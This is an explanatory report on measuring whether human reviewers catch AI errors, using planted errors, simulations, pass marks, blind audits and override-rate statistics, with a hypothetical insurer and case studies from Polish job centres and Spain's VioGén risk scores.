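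After the test, the insurer can ask reviewers which claims they thought were planted. It can also check whether reviewers caught altered outputs more often than real AI mistakes of similar difficulty. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them. Yin and colleagues add that a planted error is still useful if reviewers can identify it only by checking the output properly.

Secret tests can damage trust, particularly if managers use them to catch people out. The insurer can tell reviewers in advance that it will test them, why, and who will see the results. The European screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more alert, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch real errors. Telling reviewers still seems worthwhile, because those who discover an unannounced test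 may stop reporting problems.

The insurer also has a statistical reason not to punish individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If insurance reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, testing each with eight planted errors would give a reliability of about 0.16, so most of the difference between a good score and a bad one would be luck. Bonuses for catching planted errors raise a similar problem in small tests, although luck evens out over many payments.

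In a hospital, a planted error that the reviewer misses could hurt someone. The software therefore has to block every planted output, whatever the reviewer decides, and the hospital has to test that block before planting any errors. Even then, a colleague might read the false result before the block takes effect, and reviewing it takes time away from real patients. If the hospital can't rule out these risks, it should test reviewers away from live care.

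### Simulations and trial runs without effect

In a simulation, reviewers work through closed cases with the real software, at the planned pace and for a full session. Nobody's treatment or payment depends on the result, so the organisation can include errors that would be too dangerous to plant in live work. Reviewers must not be able to look up how each case ended.

A trial run uses current cases instead. In one version, nobody handling the cases sees the AI's outputs, as in the Boston sepsis study. This measures the AI's error rate and supplies real mistakes for later tests, but it doesn't test the reviewers. In the other version, reviewers see the outputs and make decisions, but existing staff decide each case separately and only the existing staff's decisions take effect. This would take the insurer about 67 extra hours of work a day, but it could test reviewers on current claims without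 any missed error reaching a customer.

In a simulation, where their decisions have no effect, reviewers may take less care than usual, or more because they know that someone is studying them. Simulations also tend to contain many errors, since organisers don't want to pay people to read hundreds of correct outputs. This can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be at work, as Evans and colleagues' laboratory session with radiologists suggests. A good result therefore needs to be confirmed with planted errors during a limited launch, when decisions count, but a poor result is reason enough to postpone the launch.

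### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should follow from the number of errors the organisation can tolerate. If T is the largest acceptable number of undetected errors in a period, rearranging the formula for errors that pass review gives

d ≥ 1 − T / (V × p).

The insurer expects 50 wrong recommendations a day. If it can accept ten undetected errors a day, its reviewers need to catch at least 80%. But the AI's error rate is an estimate. If it could plausibly be as high as 8%, there would be 80 wrong recommendations a day, and the reviewers would need to catch at least 87.5%. They caught 88% of the planted errors, but the lower end of their interval is 81%, which meets the first requirement and not the second.

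Serious errors need a separate pass mark. Suppose five of the 50 daily errors would each deny a customer a large valid claim, and the insurer will accept at most one such denial every two days. Reviewers must then catch 90% of these errors, and the insurer could test for that rate by planting 46 serious errors and allowing one miss. Reviewers who miss three fail the test, even though they caught 93%. A team with a true catch rate of exactly 90% would miss three or fewer 31% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the reviewers' true rate is at least 90%. It doesn't show that the rate is below 90% either, and a larger test might settle the question.

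Some pass marks are too high to test in practice. To show that a reviewer catches at least 99% of errors, an organisation would have to plant 299 errors and the reviewer would have to catch every one. If the organisation needs a rate that high because one missed error could kill someone, it should add safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer noticing errors.

The insurer also needs a limit for false rejections. The people who will be accountable for the consequences should set both limits before they see any results.

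### What to change after a failed test

A failed test is most useful if the insurer traces each missed error to its cause. The software can show whether the reviewer opened the original file and how long they spent on it. An interview soon afterwards can reveal whether they saw the problem and approved the recommendation anyway. If most reviewers never opened the file, the insurer should make it easier to reach or give them more time. If they read the right page but didn't recognise the mistake, they need training or a specialist. If they had doubts but let the recommendation through, the likely causes are targets, the effort of rejecting it, or a lack of authority.

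The insurer can also use the AI on fewer claims. With a catch rate of 60%, 20 of the 50 daily errors would get through. To reach its limit of ten without improving the reviewers, the insurer would have to stop using the AI on the claims that produce half of its errors. If reviewers also miss a larger share of errors on those claims than on the others, they will catch more than 60% of the errors that remain.

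When reviewers don't have time to check every output properly, Ghanem suggests letting the AI act alone, within set limits, on decisions that are easy to reverse and do little harm, while people audit a sample. Ghanem thinks this catches more errors at high volumes than asking people to approve everything, but the hypothesis still needs testing. For the insurer, small payments that it can correct later might qualify, but refusals of large claims would not.

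Any change calls for a new test with new errors, because reviewers will remember the old ones. Repeating the test until the team passes would defeat its purpose, because a team whose true catch rate is exactly at the pass mark has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, and up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A new version of the AI also calls for a new test, since it may make mistakes the reviewers have never seen.

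## Reading the records of a pilot

Planted errors show what reviewers catch over a week or so. A pilot, in which the organisation uses the AI on a limited share of real cases, can show how well review works over months and what the AI's own errors look like. A pilot also produces many records, but the easiest to collect can look the same whether review is good or bad.

A pilot is a poor test for rare catastrophic errors. If none occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). An insurer that finds none in 20,000 claims could still face up to about 37 a year if it handles 250,000 claims a year. Pilots also tend to have keen volunteers, extra support and a light workload, so at least part of the pilot should run at the planned pace with ordinary staff.

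### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose the insurer pilots its AI at two offices, North and South, and the AI is wrong on 4% of claims at both. The override rate is p × d + (1 − p) × f, where p is the AI error rate, so a low catch rate (d) with a high false rejection rate (f) can give the same total as the reverse:

| Per 100,000 recommendations | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (d) | 70% | 10% |
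| False rejection rate (f) | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 2,800 | 400 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 192 | 2,592 |
| Override rate | 2.99% | 2.99% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 1,200 | 3,600 |

South lets through three times as many errors as North, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the offices apart. Even if the manager knows p, one equation can't determine both d and f.

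The catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by p, which is 75% here. A very low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing if the organisation knows that the AI is wrong much more often, but the override rate can't prove that review is working.

Ghanem goes further and says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That conclusion is fair only after the reviewer has handled enough cases. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who handles 385 claims a week will have no errors to catch in about one week in seven.

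### Auditing approvals and rejections

To tell the offices apart, the insurer can draw separate random samples of approved and rejected claims and have experienced assessors decide each claim from the original file. The software should mix the samples and hide the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's decision.

About 94% of North's rejections correct a real error, compared with 13% of South's, so 30 rejections from each office would probably be enough to tell the offices apart. But rejections alone can't show that review is good. If an office rejected only the 400 most obvious errors, every rejection would be correct, but it would catch only 10% of its errors.

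The insurer therefore needs to audit approvals too, and this takes a larger sample because errors are rarer there. About 1.2% of North's approvals are wrong (call this m₁) and 3.7% of South's (m₂). For roughly a 5% risk of mistaking either office for the other, the number of approvals to audit is

n = [1.645 × (√(m₁(1 − m₁)) + √(m₂(1 − m₂))) / (m₂ − m₁)]²,

or about 400. The assessors should find around five errors in North's sample and 15 in South's. If the insurer treats ten or more as a failure, it will wrongly fail an office like North about 3% of the time and wrongly pass one like South about 7% of the time.

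The two samples together also give an estimate of the catch rate. Let O be the override rate, g the share of audited rejections where the AI was wrong, and m the share of audited approvals where it was wrong. Then

d = O × g / [O × g + (1 − O) × m].

If the assessors find five errors in 400 of North's approvals, the estimate is 70%, but chance in that sample alone gives a range of 50% to 84%. An audit of 1,600 approvals that found the same share of errors would narrow the range to 60% to 78%. A reasonable plan is to audit 400 approvals and 100 rejections at each office, which takes about 33 hours per office at four minutes a claim, and to enlarge the sample only if the result is close to the limit.

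The assessors' mistakes matter because errors among approvals are so rare. If they wrongly marked 1% of North's correct approvals as errors, the estimated catch rate would fall from 70% to about 56%. If they overlooked a third of the real errors among approvals, the estimate would rise to 78%. The insurer should have a second assessor check every suspected error and some of the approvals that the first assessor judged correct.

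### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different kinds of help. Caseworkers could reject the system's choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the share at under 4%.

If 10% of the profiles were wrong, an override rate of 1% would mean that caseworkers caught at most a tenth of the errors. But the share of wrong profiles is unknown, and it isn't clear what would make a profile wrong. The labour ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the proportions to 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect the grouping of more than a tenth of unemployed people, although their circumstances hadn't changed.

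Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, points out that the people most likely to stay unemployed aren't necessarily those who would benefit most from a programme. A caseworker could therefore have good reason to override even a perfectly accurate algorithm. Before auditing a system like this, an organisation has to decide whether assessors should judge the prediction or the decision based on it.

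The low override rate doesn't show that caseworkers agreed with the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision. They had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's. Some caseworkers influenced the result through the answers they entered, which doesn't count as an override. A pilot should therefore log changes to inputs as well as outputs.

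A national average also combines very different workplaces. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others caseworkers treated its score as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how caseworkers oversaw it. A company that pilots an AI at several sites should calculate separate figures for each site.

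### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to help decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software rates the risk of another attack. Police accept the rating about 95% of the time, officials said in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), conducted without access to the system's data, cites the same figure from a 2014 source.

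Eticas reports that officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 5% of ratings they changed include only cases where they thought the rating was too low. Officers can also be expected to agree with the software to some extent, because it works from their own answers. If a frightened woman leaves something out of her account, the officer and the software may both lack that fact.

The consequences of a low rating can be severe. The Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These percentages aren't error rates, because some women correctly rated at low risk will still be harmed. Comparing them with the figures for higher ratings wouldn't show how accurate the ratings were either, because women with higher ratings received more protection.

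The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after police had assessed them, and found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had low ratings, so if the ratings were uninformative, around 81 of the 98 women would have had one. The comparison is rough because the deaths span many years, but it suggests the ratings contain some information. It doesn't show how many of the 55 ratings an attentive officer could have corrected.

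Later decisions aren't always an independent check on the rating. In 2016 a judge refused a restraining order to a woman near Seville, citing her "negligible" risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. To learn how well officers catch ratings that are too low, specialists would need to reassess a random sample of accepted low ratings without knowing what happened afterwards, using new interviews where possible.

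### Permission requests from coding agents

AI coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Nearly all these requests may be harmless, so the approval rate can be high even when review is excellent. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reviews perfectly approves 99.9% of requests, and a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A few refusals for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan, would hide the difference. The rate also leaves out actions the user has told the agent to take without asking.

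A random audit of approvals would find almost nothing here, since 400 requests would contain 0.4 dangerous ones on average. The organisation can instead sample by type of action. Suppose that 5% of requests could delete data or send it outside the company, and that these include 90% of the dangerous requests. About 1.8% of this group would then be dangerous, so 400 of them would contain about seven dangerous requests. A smaller random sample of the other requests is still useful, in case the organisation has misjudged which types are risky.

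In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review in AI research and development. They propose that AI companies look back at how effective their oversight was, but consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend. Approval rates take much less work to collect, so companies may be tempted to rely on them instead.

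### Other signals and their innocent explanations

Careful reviewers usually spend longer on hard items, so similar times for easy and hard claims suggest skimming. But experts can be fast, and a claim the software labels as hard may just be long. Assessors can grade the difficulty of a sample without seeing the review times, then audit the hard claims that reviewers approved fastest. If those contain no more errors than the hard claims that took longer, speed probably isn't the problem. Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the time available, but a median, like a mean, can hide skimming.

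When reviewers make fewer overrides later in a shift, they may be tired, or the difficult claims may arrive in the morning. If the software spreads claims randomly over the day, assessors can compare the errors reviewers missed in the morning with those they missed in the afternoon.

A fall in the override rate over several weeks may be noise. At 1,000 claims a week and an override rate of 3%, anything from about 19 to 41 overrides a week is normal. A lasting fall could mean that reviewers have stopped checking, the AI has improved, or reviewers have learned to trust correct recommendations. If South's reviewers stopped overriding correct recommendations, their override rate would drop from 3% to 0.4% with no change in their catch rate. A monthly audit can distinguish these explanations because it estimates p, d and f separately.

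Reviewers may approve items without comment because they have nothing to add, and such approvals were common at the software company even before its AI push. An audit can compare error rates between approvals with and without comments, among claims of similar difficulty. If the approvals without comments have a higher error rate, reviewers are probably checking those items less carefully.

Reviewers may escalate few claims to a specialist because they are skilled, or because the specialist takes days to reply and they have given up asking. Assessors can mark which claims in the audit sample needed a specialist. If 20 did and reviewers escalated only four, skill doesn't explain the low number of escalations.

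A growing backlog usually means too few reviewer hours, though a brief surge or a computer fault can also cause one. Comparing claim arrivals with available hours over several weeks should show the cause. Having no backlog can also be a warning sign. If claims rise by 30% while review hours stay the same and no queue forms, the average review is 23% shorter. This may be harmless if the new claims are simpler, which the assessors can check by grading the difficulty of old and new claims.

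Reviewers' override rates also differ by chance. Someone who handles 385 claims a week with a true override rate of 3% will typically override between 5 and 18 in a week. Larger differences may arise because some reviewers specialise in difficult claims. The insurer can rule this out by having several reviewers separately check the same 100 claims, including some planted errors. This can also show whether reviewers with the same override rate disagree about which claims to override.

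### How targets distort the signals

These signals become less informative once managers reward or punish people for them. Suppose the insurer decides that a 3% override rate is too low and tells North's reviewers to reach 5%. If they meet the target by rejecting more claims at random, only about 12 of every 1,000 extra rejections will stop an error, and the insurer will have more work and many more wrong decisions to reverse.

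Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a claim open while they do something else, and they can meet a comment requirement by writing "checked" on everything. An escalation quota encourages them to send easy cases to the specialist, and a cap encourages them to keep hard ones. The quickest way to meet a backlog target is to approve more. If managers want a steady override rate throughout the shift, reviewers can save a few doubtful claims for the afternoon. If managers want everyone's rates to match, reviewers can copy each other.

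The insurer should therefore use these signals to decide where to look, but base decisions about the pilot on blind audits. Even these audits can be distorted if the assessors report to the manager whose bonus depends on expanding the pilot.

### Rules for pausing, reducing and withdrawing

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting criteria for stopping or reversing a deployment, tied to concrete failure thresholds. The insurer should write these down before the pilot, because once the AI is saving money there will be pressure to explain bad results away. Its limit is ten undetected errors per 1,000 claims, which is about 1% of approvals when reviewers override 3%. It could use the following rules:

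| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% range for errors among approvals is below 1% | Expand to the next office |
| The range includes 1% | Pause expansion and enlarge the audit |
| Proper reviews need more hours than reviewers have, or quick approvals contain more errors | Reduce volume until reviewers have enough time |
| The whole range is above 1% | Withdraw reliance on review |
| Reviewers approve an error that could cause severe harm | Suspend that type of claim and investigate |

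North had five errors in 400 approvals, which gives a range of 0.5% to 2.9%, so the insurer should pause expansion. South had 15 errors in 400, which gives a range of 2.3% to 6.1%, so the insurer should stop relying on review there and assume that reviewers catch nothing. It must then decide whether it could accept 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. If not, staff should go back to deciding claims without the AI until the insurer has fixed the review step and tested it again.

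If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 12 audits have a 46% chance of raising at least one. The insurer can therefore make a pause easy to trigger but require a second, larger audit before it withdraws reliance, unless the harm is too serious to wait for one.

### When to repeat the assessment

Ghanem recommends measuring again whether the AI and its checker fail on the same cases whenever either changes model, supplier or fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job). This matters even when the update makes the AI more accurate. Suppose an update halves the AI's error rate to 2%, but the remaining errors are subtle and North's reviewers catch only 30% of them. Undetected errors then rise from 12 to 14 per 1,000 claims, while the override rate falls from 3% to 0.8%, which a manager could easily mistake for success. The insurer's contract should require the supplier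 to announce updates early enough for the insurer to test them before they go live.

A staff cut makes a new assessment necessary even if the AI stays the same. The insurer's 13 reviewers have 71.5 hours a day for about 67 hours of work. If two leave, the remaining 11 have 60.5 hours, so either a backlog forms or reviews get shorter. Eticas cites research in which Spanish officers relied more on automated decisions as the pandemic increased their workload.

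Old and new figures may also not be comparable if the screen, the rules, the mix of cases or the available answers change. In January 2025 Spain announced that an updated VioGen would no longer rate any woman as facing no risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers who used to raise some of those ratings to "low" would no longer need to, so the override rate could fall even if they were just as careful.

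Some changes happen unannounced, such as when customers file different kinds of claims or reviewers gradually become less careful. A small monthly audit and a full one at least once a year would give the insurer a chance to notice them.
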